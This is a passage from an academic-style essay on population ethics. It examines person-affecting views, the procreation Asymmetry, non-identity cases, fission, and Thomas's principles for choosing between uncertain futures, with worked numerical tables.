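All these arguments assume a single ranking of outcomes that covers both actual and possible people. Gloor rejects this assumption in his comment on EJT's post. He holds that nothing is valuable independently of anyone's interests or goals. If we know who will exist, we can ask what would best serve their interests. But when we are deciding whom to create, neither the number of interests nor their content is fixed. Some possible people would be grateful for a happy life, and others would not mind never having existed. In Gloor's view, the facts do not determine how to combine the perspective of existing people with that of possible people.

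Gloor thinks people may reasonably commit themselves to different answers. Someone attracted by Narveson's slogan can care mainly about people who exist or are sure to exist, and observe only a minimal standard towards possible people, which he sums up as "don't be a jerk". This standard rules out acts that, on every plausible account, disregard possible people's interests. He compares someone who takes this view to a utilitarian parent who devotes most of their energy to humanity at large but would never neglect their own children so badly that any decent view of parenthood would condemn it.

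This handles Mogensen's case well. Person 1 has 5 in every outcome, so only the minimal standard matters, and creating Person 2 at −2 when we could easily have avoided it looks like a clear violation of that standard. We don't need to place D in a single order. In Francis's first case, a person who cares mainly about the hundred prefers B, while one who counts everybody equally prefers C, and Gloor sees no further fact about which outcome is better.

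Jack Malde questioned the comparison with parents. He pointed out that people can hardly help favouring their children, and that a world of neglected children would go badly by utilitarian standards too. Neither excuse, he argued, applies to favouring existing strangers over possible people. Gloor answered that he needs no excuse, because "what's best from an impartial view" has no single meaning once the population can vary.

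Gloor's position is consistent, but he has given up on showing that nothing of value is lost in a forgone future, in a sense that should persuade people with other goals. On his view, a defender of neutrality can say they have lost nothing they care about, a total utilitarian can say they have lost almost everything, and neither has made a mistake. He counts antinatalism as equally defensible.

### Conceding the value and keeping the permission

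A simpler way to avoid contradiction is to concede that happy lives add value and keep only the deontic Asymmetry. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley uses the name "Deontic Principle of Neutrality" for the claim that we may create happy people but don't have to. Thomas's theory of justifying reasons leaves room for this position. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, likewise asks whether we are ever *required* to create people just because they would be happy.

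In the 2025 discussion, Mogensen called views of this kind "a lot more plausible". He found the claim that additional happy lives do not make an outcome better "very hard to defend". The arguments above suggest why. In Francis's first case, we can accept that C is better than B, that B is better than A, and therefore that C is better than A, but still say that we may choose A. In Mogensen's case, we can say that B is better than A, as it seems to be, because we no longer have to deny that D is better than A.

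Meacham's observation about ordinary moral judgments directly supports option-dependence about permission, the view that what we may do depends on what else we could do. The main objection to option-dependence, Mogensen's point that outcomes can arise by chance, doesn't apply to this view, since only options can be permitted or forbidden. But views about permission have problems of their own, especially when our choices determine which people will exist.

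A defender who makes this retreat still cannot show that a forgone future is no loss, because they have conceded that C is better than A. They could still adopt Hurka's idea of diminishing value and argue that C is only slightly better. But they would then have to explain why a gain of 59 units each for ten billion people matters so much when we compare C with B, while all of those people's happiness matters so little when we compare C with A.

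## Futures with different people in them

Someone who claims only that we are permitted not to create happy people still needs a view about *which* people we may create. Humanity will probably have descendants whatever it does about superintelligence, but who they are will depend on what it does. According to *Infinite utility* (2021), we can plausibly assume that any two futures eventually share no individuals. A theory that compares outcomes only when they contain the same people would give no guidance about nearly all of the long-term future.

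Pummer's Carbon Policy example resembles Parfit's case about energy. Cutting emissions would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive today, but the trillions of people alive two centuries from now and later would have much better lives. They would also be different people from the trillions who would exist if we carried on as usual, whose lives would still be worth living. This is the non-identity problem again, because it seems clear that we ought to cut emissions even though carrying on as usual would not be worse for anyone.

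### Amy or Bobby

The simplest case is One-Shot Non-Identity, which Thornley uses in the post signed EJT. We must create either Amy, whose life would be barely good (welfare 1), or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (welfare 100). Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views require us to create Bobby. Horton, Podgorski and Spencer hold narrow views, and Hare, Parfit and Frick have defended wide ones. If creating nobody were also an option, both kinds of view would permit it.

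Many people find the narrow verdict hard to believe, but a growing number of philosophers accept it, so Thornley does not rest his case on it. He adds a third option, which turns the case into Expanded Non-Identity:

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | never exists |
| Bobby alone | never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

A narrow view now has to imply at least one of three things:

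- We may still create Amy alone. But creating both would be much better for Amy, would add only a person with a good life, and would leave the two of them equally well off.
- We may create both. But this lowers Bobby from 100 to 10 for the sake of adding Amy with a mediocre life, and we can make Bobby's forgone welfare as high as we like.
- We may create only Bobby. But then the option of creating both makes it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before, even though creating both is itself wrong.

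Thornley illustrates the last result with an old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter told him there was also cherry.

Different narrow theories face different parts of the trilemma. Horton's theory permits us to create Amy alone, as it did when both could have had 49. A theory that minimises total harm and identifies people in the ordinary way has Morgenbesser's problem. Creating Amy alone harms her by 9, creating both harms Bobby by 90, and creating Bobby alone harms nobody, so the theory forbids creating Amy alone. If we could not create both, creating Amy alone would harm nobody either, and the theory would permit it.

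In June 2024, Michael St Jules returned to Thornley's post to say that he had become more sympathetic to narrow views, and he defended the Morgenbesser pattern. Morgenbesser's story is funny because the availability of cherry pie is no reason to switch from apple to blueberry. In Thornley's case, St Jules argued, there is a reason to switch on person-affecting views. One way to spell out that reason is that once it is possible to create both people, Amy could have had 10, so creating her at 1 shortchanges her in a way it did not before. St Jules also pointed out that there is nothing odd about changing your mind when you learn more about your options.

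This is a good reply, and we do judge some acts by what else the agent could have done. In a case of Pummer's, you can make a great sacrifice to save two strangers, make the same sacrifice to save only one of them, or save neither. You may save neither, but it would be wrong to save only one. In Pummer's case, however, the option that makes the partial rescue wrong is itself permissible, whereas Amy complains that we failed to do something that would have been wrong. A defender has to allow that complaint. Horton designed his theory to dismiss such complaints, so he has to permit us to leave her at 1.

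St Jules also conceded that if you are indifferent between Amy and Bobby, but an option like creating both might turn up later, you should choose Bobby to be safe. In practice, then, someone with a narrow view might often act like someone with a wide one.

### Ann and the Bobs

Jacob Nebel of Princeton University discussed a related puzzle in his Parfit Memorial Lecture, "The Procreation Asymmetry: Some Puzzles", given in Oxford on 16 June 2025. He accepts that happy lives make the world better and defends only the deontic Asymmetry. Heller (2025) reports in *2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture* that Nebel distinguished what we ought to do from what we must do. For example, a restaurant's employees must wash their hands, while its customers ought to but break no rule if they don't. Perhaps creating happy people, when it requires no sacrifice, is likewise something we ought to do but don't have to.

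That distinction removes one objection, but the Asymmetry still conflicts with other principles about what we may do. Nebel's example has three options, shown here with illustrative numbers:

| | Ann | Each of many Bobs |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | never exists |
| Unequal Big | 60 | 10 |
| Equal Big | 50 | 50 |

The conflict arises in three steps:

1. Unequal Big is wrong when Equal Big is available. It is worse for more people, worse for them by a larger amount, and less equal. Nebel calls the principle behind this step "Not-Elitism", because it would be elitist to put Ann's extra ten units first.
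2. If Small is permissible, so is Unequal Big, which is better for Ann and adds only happy people. This is the "Benign Addition" principle. Since Unequal Big is wrong, Small must be wrong too.
3. Only Equal Big is left. But Equal Big is just Small with many happy people added, so we are required to create happy people.

Francis's argument about the hundred people and the ten billion has almost the same structure as Nebel's puzzle. But Nebel's puzzle is about what is permissible from the start, so conceding that happy lives make an outcome better does not solve it. The lecture's abstract, *The Procreation Asymmetry* (University of Oxford, 2025), calls the inconsistency a more fundamental problem than reconciling the Asymmetry with the goodness of happy lives.

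Nebel answers that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody. As a starting point, he suggests that you wrong people if you make them worse off than they would have been under an option that is better overall. But you do not wrong them if the only way to make them better off would wrong somebody else whom your act does not wrong. Unequal Big wrongs the Bobs, who could have had 50. Small does not wrong the Bobs, because they never exist, and it does not wrong Ann, because the only way to give her more would wrong the Bobs. So Small and Equal Big are both permissible, and we should reject Benign Addition.

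This elegant solution uses the goodness of outcomes to decide who has been wronged. But in Expanded Non-Identity, the same rules permit us to create Amy at 1. Creating both people would wrong Bobby, since creating him alone has a higher total (100 instead of 20) and is better for him. Amy therefore has no complaint about being left at 1. The rules also permit us to create Amy in the original two-option case, because nobody there is worse off than they could have been. In Carbon Policy, the trillions of future people would have no complaint under these rules.

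### How Meacham pairs people

Wide views need a way to say that the people in a poor future could have been better off, even though the same people could not have existed in a better one. Meacham provides one in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* by changing how we match people across outcomes.

His theory starts from the rule that we should minimise total harm, measured from each person's "peak", the highest welfare they have in any available outcome (with non-existence counting as 0). Suppose we can create either nobody or two people, one at 5 and the other at −5. Creating nobody does no harm, while creating the pair does 5 units of harm. The rule therefore implies the Asymmetry, but when a future contains both happy and miserable people, it counts only the misery, so it doesn't answer Holtug's objection about extinction.

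The verdict in non-identity cases depends on who counts as the same person. Meacham discusses Parfit's example of a girl who can either have a child at fourteen, whom she could not look after well, or have a different child at twenty-one. The first child would have a welfare of 5 and the second 10. If we treat them as two people, neither has less than the highest welfare they could have, and the girl may choose either option. If we treat them as one person, having the child at fourteen does 5 units of harm, and she ought to wait.

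Meacham borrows the second treatment from the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's theory, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if, in another possible world, someone sufficiently like Bob is a plumber. Lewis called such a person a *counterpart* of Bob, and he let the standard of likeness vary with the conversation. When we say that the girl should wait to give her child a better start, the child she would have now and the child she would have later are counterparts, but when we discuss sperm and eggs they are not. Meacham does not want right and wrong to vary in this way, so he proposes a fixed relation for moral purposes. As Thornley describes them, his "saturating" relations first match people who exist in both worlds with themselves, then pair the others until as many people as possible are matched. This makes Amy and Bobby counterparts, so creating Amy does 99 units of harm and we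 must create Bobby.

When futures differ in size, pairing leaves some people without counterparts. Suppose one future contains ten billion people at 60 and another contains a trillion different people at 50. We can form only ten billion pairs. In the larger future, ten billion people are each 10 units below their counterparts, while the other 990 billion have no counterparts and so no shortfall. Meacham's rule therefore requires the smaller future. If we raise the trillion to 61, it requires the larger one, but the extra 990 billion lives make no difference in either case.

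The obvious worry is that Amy's 99 units of "harm" consist in the fact that someone else could have lived well. Thornley remarks that wide views are hard to square with the person-affecting restriction, since creating Bobby is better for nobody. Meacham has a good reason to want one fixed relation, but ordinary identity is also fixed, so this reason doesn't favor his relation over identity. The main argument for his relation is that it gives verdicts most of us want, and total utilitarians can say the same of their view in the case of Amy and Bobby.

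### Two levers

Wide views already forbid creating Amy alone when the only alternative is Bobby alone, so they can forbid it in Expanded Non-Identity without Morgenbesser's problem. But they run into trouble when we make the choices one at a time. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, we first irrevocably decide whether to create Amy at 1, and then decide whether to create Bobby at 100. Each choice on its own is between a happy person and nobody, so a person-affecting view permits either option. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we reach the outcome that wide views forbid us to choose in One-Shot Non-Identity.

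Thornley asks us to imagine two levers. Pulling the left one down creates Amy, and pulling the right one down prevents Bobby.

| | Right lever up | Right lever down |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever up | Bobby alone | nobody |
| Left lever down | both | Amy alone |

A *permissive* wide view allows us to pull one lever and then the other. Suppose someone ties the levers together, so that we can pull only both or neither. The only possible outcomes are then that only Amy exists or only Bobby does, and the same view forbids pulling both levers. It is strange that whether we may pull both should depend on whether they are tied together.

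A *restrictive* wide view never allows the sequence, so our obligations depend on our past. If a friend asks you whether to have a child, you need to know about the friend's earlier decisions before you can answer. Having the child is obligatory if your friend already has a child with a worse life than the new one would have. But it is forbidden, however good the new child's life would be, if your friend once declined to have a child who would have been even happier. Or suppose that one generation settles a planet with people at welfare level 1, and centuries later another generation can settle a second planet with people at level 100. On the restrictive view, the later generation would need to know what the earlier one did to work out whether it may stay at home.

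No wide view can avoid both kinds of dependence, as Thornley shows by contradiction:

1. When the levers are tied together, a wide view makes it wrong to pull both.
2. If tying them makes no difference, it is also wrong to pull both when they are separate. So once we have pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
3. If past choices make no difference, it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we never touched the left one.
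4. But pulling the right lever is just declining to create Bobby. So we are required to create Bobby, which every person-affecting view denies.

The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers together matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley replies with a case that has four buttons, one for each result in the table. No option has been removed, so Risberg's suggestion implies that we may press the button for Amy alone, even though we could press the one for Bobby alone instead. Few people attracted to wide views would accept that.

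St Jules proposed judging whole plans in advance. A plan that ends with Amy alone is wrong while we can still choose one that ends with Bobby alone, whether it involves buttons, loose levers or tied ones. Once we have pulled the left lever, Amy will exist and Bobby alone is no longer possible, so we may then pull the right lever. If anyone made a mistake, it was failing to commit earlier. He compared this to another of Parfit's cases, in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the hitchhiker can be trusted to pay once they reach town.

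Thornley replied that the hitchhiker has an obvious reason to make a binding commitment, which is to survive. Committing ourselves to create Bobby is not better for Amy. If it is better for Bobby, we seem to have a reason to create him even when Amy is not involved. St Jules answered that the commitment is better "for people" in the wide sense, which will satisfy those who already accept a wide view. His proposal gives sensible verdicts on the buttons and the levers, but it makes our duty to create Bobby depend on our earlier actions, which, unlike a promise or a debt, gave nobody a claim on us.

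Gloor looks at the agent's attitude instead, and argues that creating only Amy when we could easily have created only Bobby shows that we ignored the interests of possible people. This changes if the better option takes real effort. A twenty-year-old who wants a child need not wait fifteen years for a technology that would guarantee a happier one, though waiting might be admirable. This view fits how people think about parenthood, but it makes the duty to create the better-off person fairly weak.

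### Less suffering instead of more happiness

Pummer offers a solution to the non-identity problem that does not involve matching different people across outcomes. Like Thomas, he distinguishes reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only permit it, but he applies the distinction to the suffering and happiness within a single life. The suffering gives us a requiring reason not to create the life, even if it is happy overall, while the happiness gives us a permitting reason to create it.

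If a person would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, the six months count against creating them, but the sixty years are enough to make it permissible. The view therefore avoids antinatalism without requiring us to create the person.

Suppose we must create either this person or someone else who would be just as happy but would also suffer for twenty years. The second person's suffering gives us a much stronger requiring reason not to create them, and they would have no extra happiness to offset it, so we must create the first. In Carbon Policy, if the people of a hotter world would suffer more, we can be required to cut emissions because of their suffering, even though their lives would be worth living.

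This result is attractive because the complaint belongs to someone who would exist. However, it covers only some of the cases that wide views cover. If Amy and Bobby would both live without any suffering, requiring reasons do not favour Bobby, however much happier he would be. Clare's choice is harder still, because a child who lives to eighty may well suffer more in total than one who dies suddenly at forty, so suffering alone would favour conceiving now. The extra forty years of happiness could permit her to wait but, given only these two kinds of reason, could not require it.

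Pummer once thought it would be wrong not to push a button that would create billions of happy people on Eden-like planets without requiring any sacrifice. He now denies that happiness alone can require us to create people.

### The sequence argument

Breaking a choice into steps also provides an argument against the claim that we have no reason to create happy people. In *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, Adelstein (2024) describes two buttons. The first creates a person who will live happily for seventy years and gives a seventy-year-old stranger an extra year of life. The second, which becomes available afterwards, cancels the stranger's extra year and lets the new person live to ninety.

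The argument has three premises:

1. We should press the first button, since it helps the stranger and harms no one, even though we will later have the chance to press the second.
2. Having pressed it, we should press the second, because the new person is now certain to exist and gains twenty years while the stranger loses one.
3. If we should press two buttons in order, we should press a single button that has the same effects.

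The single button creates a person who lives happily to ninety and leaves the stranger as they were. So we should press a button whose only effect is to create a happy person.

A believer in greedy neutrality will reject the first premise, because creating someone can cancel the good of an extra year for a stranger. Adelstein replies that *some* benefit must be large enough to make creating someone worthwhile. If the first button gave an existing person seventy more happy years, and the second replaced them with three hundred more for the newcomer, each would still seem worth pressing. A defender could block this version by adding a ceiling on how well a life can go. Suppose that no life can exceed 100,000 units, that creating someone is worthwhile only if existing people gain at least 50,000, and that we should redirect this benefit only if the newcomer would gain at least four times as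 much. The newcomer would then need at least 200,000 units, twice the ceiling. This position is consistent but looks contrived. The strict form of greedy neutrality, which puts no limit on how much good a new life can cancel, would deny that any benefit is large enough. It implies that creating a happy person can cancel the good of rescuing ten people from agony.

The more promising reply is to look ahead. If we know we would press the second button, then pressing the first means creating a happy person and helping no stranger, so we have no reason to press it. St Jules's advice to judge whole plans leads to the same answer. Adelstein objects that we would be turning down an act because it will let us do something else worthwhile. We would also prefer a button that only gives a stranger 8 units to one that gives 10 and makes the second button available.

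That is a real drawback, but a defender can explain it. Creating a person changes whose interests we must consider, so an agent who cares about the stranger now can foresee caring more about the new person later. Some people similarly decide not to have children because they know how much attention the children would take from others. Adelstein also concludes only that we have *some* reason to create happy people, not that we must. This conclusion conflicts with Frick's and Aaron's theories, but Nebel can accept it, and so can Pummer, who thinks that a permitting reason still counts in favour of an act.

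### When one person becomes two

All person-affecting views depend on which people are extra, meaning they need not have existed. Thornley tests this idea with a fission case based on Parfit's work. Surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue into both.

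| | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | never exists | never exists |
| Split | 70 | 100 | 100 |

If Lefty and Righty are both extra, hard views forbid the split, because the only person who is not extra drops from 80 to 70. But the split seems good for Anna. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would in effect go on to enjoy another 100 units. It is hard to see how Righty's survival could make that worse for her. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Hard views would then forbid what seems good for the one person they are supposed to protect. Counting only one of the two as extra would be arbitrary, since they start out exactly alike.

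A compromise is to give each of them half weight, perhaps because it is indeterminate which one is extra. Thornley answers with different numbers:

| | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | never exists | never exists |
| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 |

The unequal split seems better for Anna than no split, because she would have 100 units with Lefty alone, and adding Righty's good life doesn't make the outcome worse for her. The equal split seems better still, because its total is higher and evenly shared. But with half weights the equal split scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so a hard view still requires us to leave her at 80.

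The remaining possibility is that neither person produced by fission is extra and both count in full. Fission then brings back the implications that made total utilitarianism unattractive. Suppose we can divide everyone, at the start of a wonderful life, into a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. If we add up welfare and must do what is best, we are required to divide them whenever the number of resulting people is large enough. This is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which the additional lives come from dividing people rather than creating new ones.

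The same goes for sacrifices for the distant future. Imagine that people reproduce by dividing every seventy years and that survival would lead to 10^17 wonderful stretches of life. Eight billion people would then have to give up nearly all their welfare to raise the chance of survival by about 8 in 100 million, which is eight billion divided by 10^17. (Thornley's figure is ten times larger, apparently by a slip.)

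These results may come from adding up welfare, or from the demand that we always do what is best. But a total utilitarian who gave up either assumption could also avoid the original problems, without adopting a person-affecting view. The fission problem weakens one of the main reasons for holding person-affecting views, at least for readers who trust their judgments about cases in which people divide, but it does not show that the views are false. Readers who find such cases too strange to judge can reasonably give the problem less weight than the lever cases, which involve only ordinary births.

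### A barely good future or a superb one

Suppose humanity can bring about a future of 10^17 people at wellbeing level 1, a future of 10^17 different people at level 100, or no future people. Nobody would be miserable, and unless the table shows otherwise, people alive today would do equally well in all three cases.

| Choice | Narrow view | Wide view |
|---|---|---|
| Superb future or no future people | either | either |
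| Barely good future or no future people | either | either |
| Superb future or barely good future | either | superb |
| Superb future at a slight cost to everyone alive, or barely good future at no cost | either (soft) or barely good (hard) | superb |

The last row has the structure of Carbon Policy. On a hard narrow view, living people may not accept even a small loss so that different people will have far better lives, whereas on a wide view we compare that loss with 99 units for each of 10^17 people.

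Narrow views count living people, children who will be born soon enough to exist under either choice, and anyone whose life would be miserable. But after a few centuries, everyone alive will owe their existence to the choice. If lives in the worse future would be even barely good, a narrow view permits humanity to choose it over a superb future that would require no sacrifice. A wide view forbids this, though it still permits humanity to create neither group of people.

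## Choosing between uncertain futures

People can only change the odds of a superb future or a barely good one, for instance by making extinction a little less likely. Total utilitarians can simply choose the act with the highest expected total welfare, which is found by multiplying the total welfare of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. Defenders of the Asymmetry have mostly lacked a comparable method. Arrhenius and Stefánsson remark in *Population Ethics under Risk* (2020) that population ethics has largely ignored uncertainty. In his doctoral thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), Thomas asked how neutrality should apply to acts that only change the risk of extinction, but he left the question open and proposed an answer three years later.

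### Why expected welfare is not enough

Adding probabilities to an existing theory, such as the theory that minimises total harm, is harder than it might seem. Thomas shows how three attempts fail.

One could minimise *expected* harm. Suppose we can create Eve, who will have a welfare of 100 if a coin lands heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. Creating her involves a tiny expected harm and not creating her involves none, so this theory forbids creating her. It also forbids having children at all, since any child might turn out to have a bad life.

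One could instead compare each person's expected welfare under the different acts, counting non-existence as zero. But then if we could create Eve with a welfare of 10 and don't, she counts as losing 10 units, and the view becomes total utilitarianism.

Or one could consider only how well off Eve can expect to be *if* she exists. Suppose we can choose between two options. In the first, she will certainly exist with a welfare of −10. In the second, she will almost certainly never exist, but there is a minute chance that she will exist with a welfare of −11. Since −10 is better than −11, this method implies that we should choose the first option, which makes her misery certain.

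### Three principles

Thomas therefore starts with more basic principles about when two choices are so alike that we must treat them the same way. The tables below assume a fair coin, and "10 or 4" means that a person gets 10 under the first act and 4 under the second.

**Personwise supervenience** is the principle that the same acts are permissible in two choices if every person has the same probability of facing each combination of results in both. (In philosophy, "supervenience" means that one set of facts depends wholly on another.)

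| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: Adam | 10 or 4 | 3 or 6 |
| First choice: Eve | 8 or 2 | 1 or 7 |
| Second choice: Adam | 3 or 6 | 10 or 4 |
| Second choice: Eve | 8 or 2 | 1 or 7 |

Adam's results for heads and tails have swapped, but he still has a 50 per cent chance of each pair, so nothing has changed from his point of view.

**Statewise supervenience** compares two choices separately for each way the world might turn out. Suppose the results depend on a coin toss. If the same number of people face each combination of results in both choices on heads, and likewise on tails, then the same acts are permissible in both.

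| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: Adam | 10 or 4 | 3 or 6 |
| First choice: Eve | 8 or 2 | 1 or 7 |
| Second choice: Adam | 8 or 2 | 3 or 6 |
| Second choice: Eve | 10 or 4 | 1 or 7 |

Here Adam and Eve have changed places on heads. The principle expresses impartiality, since it makes no difference which of them gets which results.

**Scale invariance** says that multiplying the number of people makes no difference if the newcomers' prospects exactly copy those of the original people.

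| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: Adam | 10 or 5 | 0 or never exists |
| Second choice: Adam | 10 or 5 | 0 or never exists |
| Second choice: Eve | 10 or 5 | 0 or never exists |

Some egalitarians reject the personwise principle because they care whether people are well off at the same time. Hurka's idea that extra lives add less and less value conflicts with the principle of scale invariance.

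The statewise principle matters most for the Asymmetry. Suppose one act creates Eve at welfare level 1 if a coin lands heads, and a second act creates her at level 10 if it lands tails. We may be tempted to choose the second act for Eve's sake. Now suppose the first act creates Ann at level 1 on heads, and the second creates a different person, Bea, at level 10 on tails. The second act does nothing for Ann, so the temptation is weaker. Yet under the statewise principle, we must treat the two choices alike.

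Thomas defends this with an argument he admits looks suspicious. We can call whoever is Eve on heads "Ann" and whoever is Eve on tails "Bea". The choice about Eve then becomes the choice about Ann and Bea, although only the labels have changed. Anyone who wants to treat the choices differently has to explain which labels are right, which is hard when we don't know who future people will be.

### What the theorem does

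Thomas proves that if all three principles hold, our verdicts about choices without risk settle every choice with risk. The proof assumes that there are finitely many people and possible outcomes, and that every probability is a fraction of whole numbers. Verdicts about choices in which only one person might exist would also settle all other choices.

If we maximise total welfare when there is no risk, for example, we must maximise expected total welfare when there is. The result for average welfare is more surprising. In a talk on the paper, Thomas explains that someone who maximises the average in riskless cases must maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people. Suppose a fair coin gives us one person with welfare 100 if it lands heads and nine people with welfare 0 if it lands tails. The expected average is 50, but this gamble scores only 10, because the expected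 total is 50 and the expected number of people is 5.

The theorem also bears on futures that mix happy and miserable lives. In Mixed Addition, we can create nobody, or two people at 10 and one at −1. Three steps turn this into a choice about a single child:

1. Suppose a fair draw decides which of the three people has the bad life. Whatever the result, two people have 10 and one has −1, so by the statewise principle the draw makes no difference.
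2. Each person now has two chances in three of 10 and one in three of −1. By the personwise principle, it makes no difference if they all share the same luck instead, so that all three have 10 or all three have −1.
3. Three people with identical prospects are a scaled-up version of one. By scale invariance, we must treat the choice like one about a single child with two chances in three of 10 and one in three of −1.

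The same reasoning works for other proportions. If a couple may have a child with a one-in-a-million chance of a miserable life, then humanity may create a population in which one person in a million is miserable, provided the welfare levels match. Nearly everyone accepts that parents may take *some* risk of this kind, so this is a better argument against Holtug's pro-extinction verdict than an appeal to intuition alone.

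When a child takes a gamble, the same person might suffer or flourish, whereas in Mixed Addition Abel suffers and other people flourish. Someone who thinks this difference matters will reject one of the argument's first two steps. Thomas acknowledges that his principles concern impartial beneficence and leave some egalitarian concerns aside.

### Paying for new lives

The theorem doesn't determine what we should do when there is no risk, and people who accept the Asymmetry disagree about cases where creating new people makes existing people worse off. In one such case, which Thomas calls Costly Addition, we can either leave Adam as the only person, with welfare 10, or create Eve and Cain, with all three at 9. Hard views require us not to create Eve and Cain, while soft views permit either option.

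A hard view forbids creating happy people whenever this lowers the average welfare of those who exist anyway. A typical soft view allows it as long as total welfare does not fall, and here total welfare rises from 10 to 27.

Hard views fit the judgment, which Roberts has emphasised, that we ought to feed a starving child rather than create a new happy child. They also imply that we must not bring about the outcome in Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion at existing people's expense, whereas a soft view may allow this.

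But the theorem is a problem for hard views. By the same three steps, Costly Addition is equivalent to a choice about Eve alone, between a one-in-three chance that she exists with welfare 10 and a certainty that she exists with welfare 9. Roberts thinks we may choose either, which seems right. A hard view requires us to choose the first, under which Eve will probably never exist but will have one more unit of welfare if she does.

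Only Thomas's 2019 working paper covers hard views in detail. The published 2022 version develops two theories, which differ over the non-identity problem, and gives new arguments that creating good lives can justify doing harm. Still, Thomas said in his talk that views that are both "wide" and "hard" are probably the most popular type.

### The wide, hard rule

A wide view lets us compare different people's welfare when one group would replace another. To apply the rule in Thomas's working paper, take two futures and suppose that the larger one contains *m* contingent people with an average welfare of *a*, while the smaller contains *n* contingent people with an average of *b*. The strength of the reason to choose the larger future is the sum of three terms:

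- the total welfare of necessary people in the larger future, minus their total in the smaller one
- *n* × (*a* − *b*)
- (*m* − *n*) × *a*, but only if *a* is negative

If the sum is positive, we ought to choose the larger future. If it is negative, we ought to choose the smaller one, and if it is zero, we may choose either.

The second term takes the number of contingent people in the smaller future and treats that many as though they were the same people in both futures. The third term covers the surplus, the extra contingent people in the larger future. No particular people belong to the surplus, so the rule, unlike Meacham's theory, does not pair anyone with a counterpart. It gives the surplus its share of the contingent people's total welfare and ignores that share if it is positive.

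Suppose that necessary people are unaffected and the smaller future contains 100 contingent people at 50. The larger one contains a million different people:

| Welfare of the million | 100 people either way | Surplus of 999,900 | Wide, hard rule | Total utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 × 30 = 3,000 | ignored | +3,000 | +79,995,000 |
| 49 | 100 × −1 = −100 | ignored | −100 | +48,995,000 |
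| −1 | 100 × −51 = −5,100 | −999,900 | −1,005,000 | −1,005,000 |

In the first row, the reason to choose the larger future is strong enough to require existing people to sacrifice just under 3,000 units, and it would be no stronger with 10^38 newcomers instead of a million. In the second row, lowering everyone's welfare by one unit, from 50 to 49, makes it wrong to choose the larger future. When the newcomers are miserable, the rule agrees exactly with total utilitarianism.

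If the smaller future has no contingent people, *n* is zero, and the happiness of the surplus people gives us no reason to create them. The rule therefore implies the Asymmetry. Because it uses averages, it also permits us to create a population that includes some miserable people, provided that lives in that population are good on average and nobody else is made worse off.

Under uncertainty, Thomas uses the expected number of contingent people and the expected total welfare of each group. The average is then the expected total divided by the expected number, as in the coin-toss example above.

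### When the best choice goes round in a circle

The rule compares two futures at a time, and these comparisons can form a cycle. Thomas gives this example:

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | never exists | never exists |
| Option 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Option 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

We ought to choose option 2 over option 1, because Adam gains 5, and option 3 over option 2, because the same three people gain 30 between them. But on a hard view we ought to choose option 1 over option 3, because Adam gains 5 and we have no duty to create Eve and Cain. So whichever option we choose, we ought to have chosen another one over it.

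Elections can produce the same pattern. Even if each voter has a consistent ranking, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Thomas treats the strength of a reason like the size of a majority and borrows Schulze's "beatpath" voting method. A path is a series of steps from one option to another, where each step goes to an option we ought to choose over the previous one. A path is only as strong as its weakest step. It is wrong to choose an option if a path leads from it to another and every path back is weaker.

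The path from option 2 to option 3 has a strength of 30, while the path back, through option 1, has a strength of 5. That rules out option 2. The paths between options 1 and 3 have a strength of 5 in both directions, so we may choose either option.

The political theorist Thomas Schwartz proposed an older method that ignores the strength of reasons and would permit all three options. This becomes absurd if we add copies of the options, changed only so that Adam is slightly worse off. With enough copies, repeating the cycle leads to an option just like option 1 except that Adam has lost a million units, and Schwartz's method permits that too. Beatpath does not, because the reasons leading down to the options that are worse for Adam are slightly weaker than those leading back up.

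Under Beatpath, adding an option can, surprisingly, require us to create happy people when we would otherwise be free not to. Suppose a hundred existing people have a welfare of 40 whether they live alone (A) or alongside ten billion others at 100 (C). If these are the only options, we may choose either. Now add B, in which the ten billion also exist and everyone has 41. The hundred each gain 1 from moving from A to B, which gives that step a strength of 100, and the step from B to C is far stronger. No path leads back from C to A, so we must choose C.

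Nebel's theory of wronging people avoids that kind of requirement, but Thomas's theories imply it. On his hard views, a loss to the living can remove the requirement. If the hundred had only 38 in C, a path of strength 200 would lead back to A, and we would have to choose A. On his soft views, the newcomers' happiness would cancel the reason to go back, and we would still have to choose C. So a defender of the Asymmetry who adopts this method cannot say that humanity is always free to forgo a happy future, because that depends on whether there is an intermediate future that would benefit the living.

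The method is also limited to cases where we can always compare the strengths of our reasons and the number of options is finite. Thomas leaves aside choices made in sequence, which caused the trouble with the two levers.

### Preventing extinction or improving what follows

To see what his theories imply for the long run, Thomas imagines three kinds of future. A great future contains 10^20 people with lives well worth living, a drab one contains as many people with lives that are on average barely worth living, and an extinct one contains no future people. The table puts illustrative probabilities on his three options:

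| | 98 per cent | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | great | drab | extinct |
| B: remove the extinction risk | great | drab | great |
| C: improve the trajectory | great | great | extinct |

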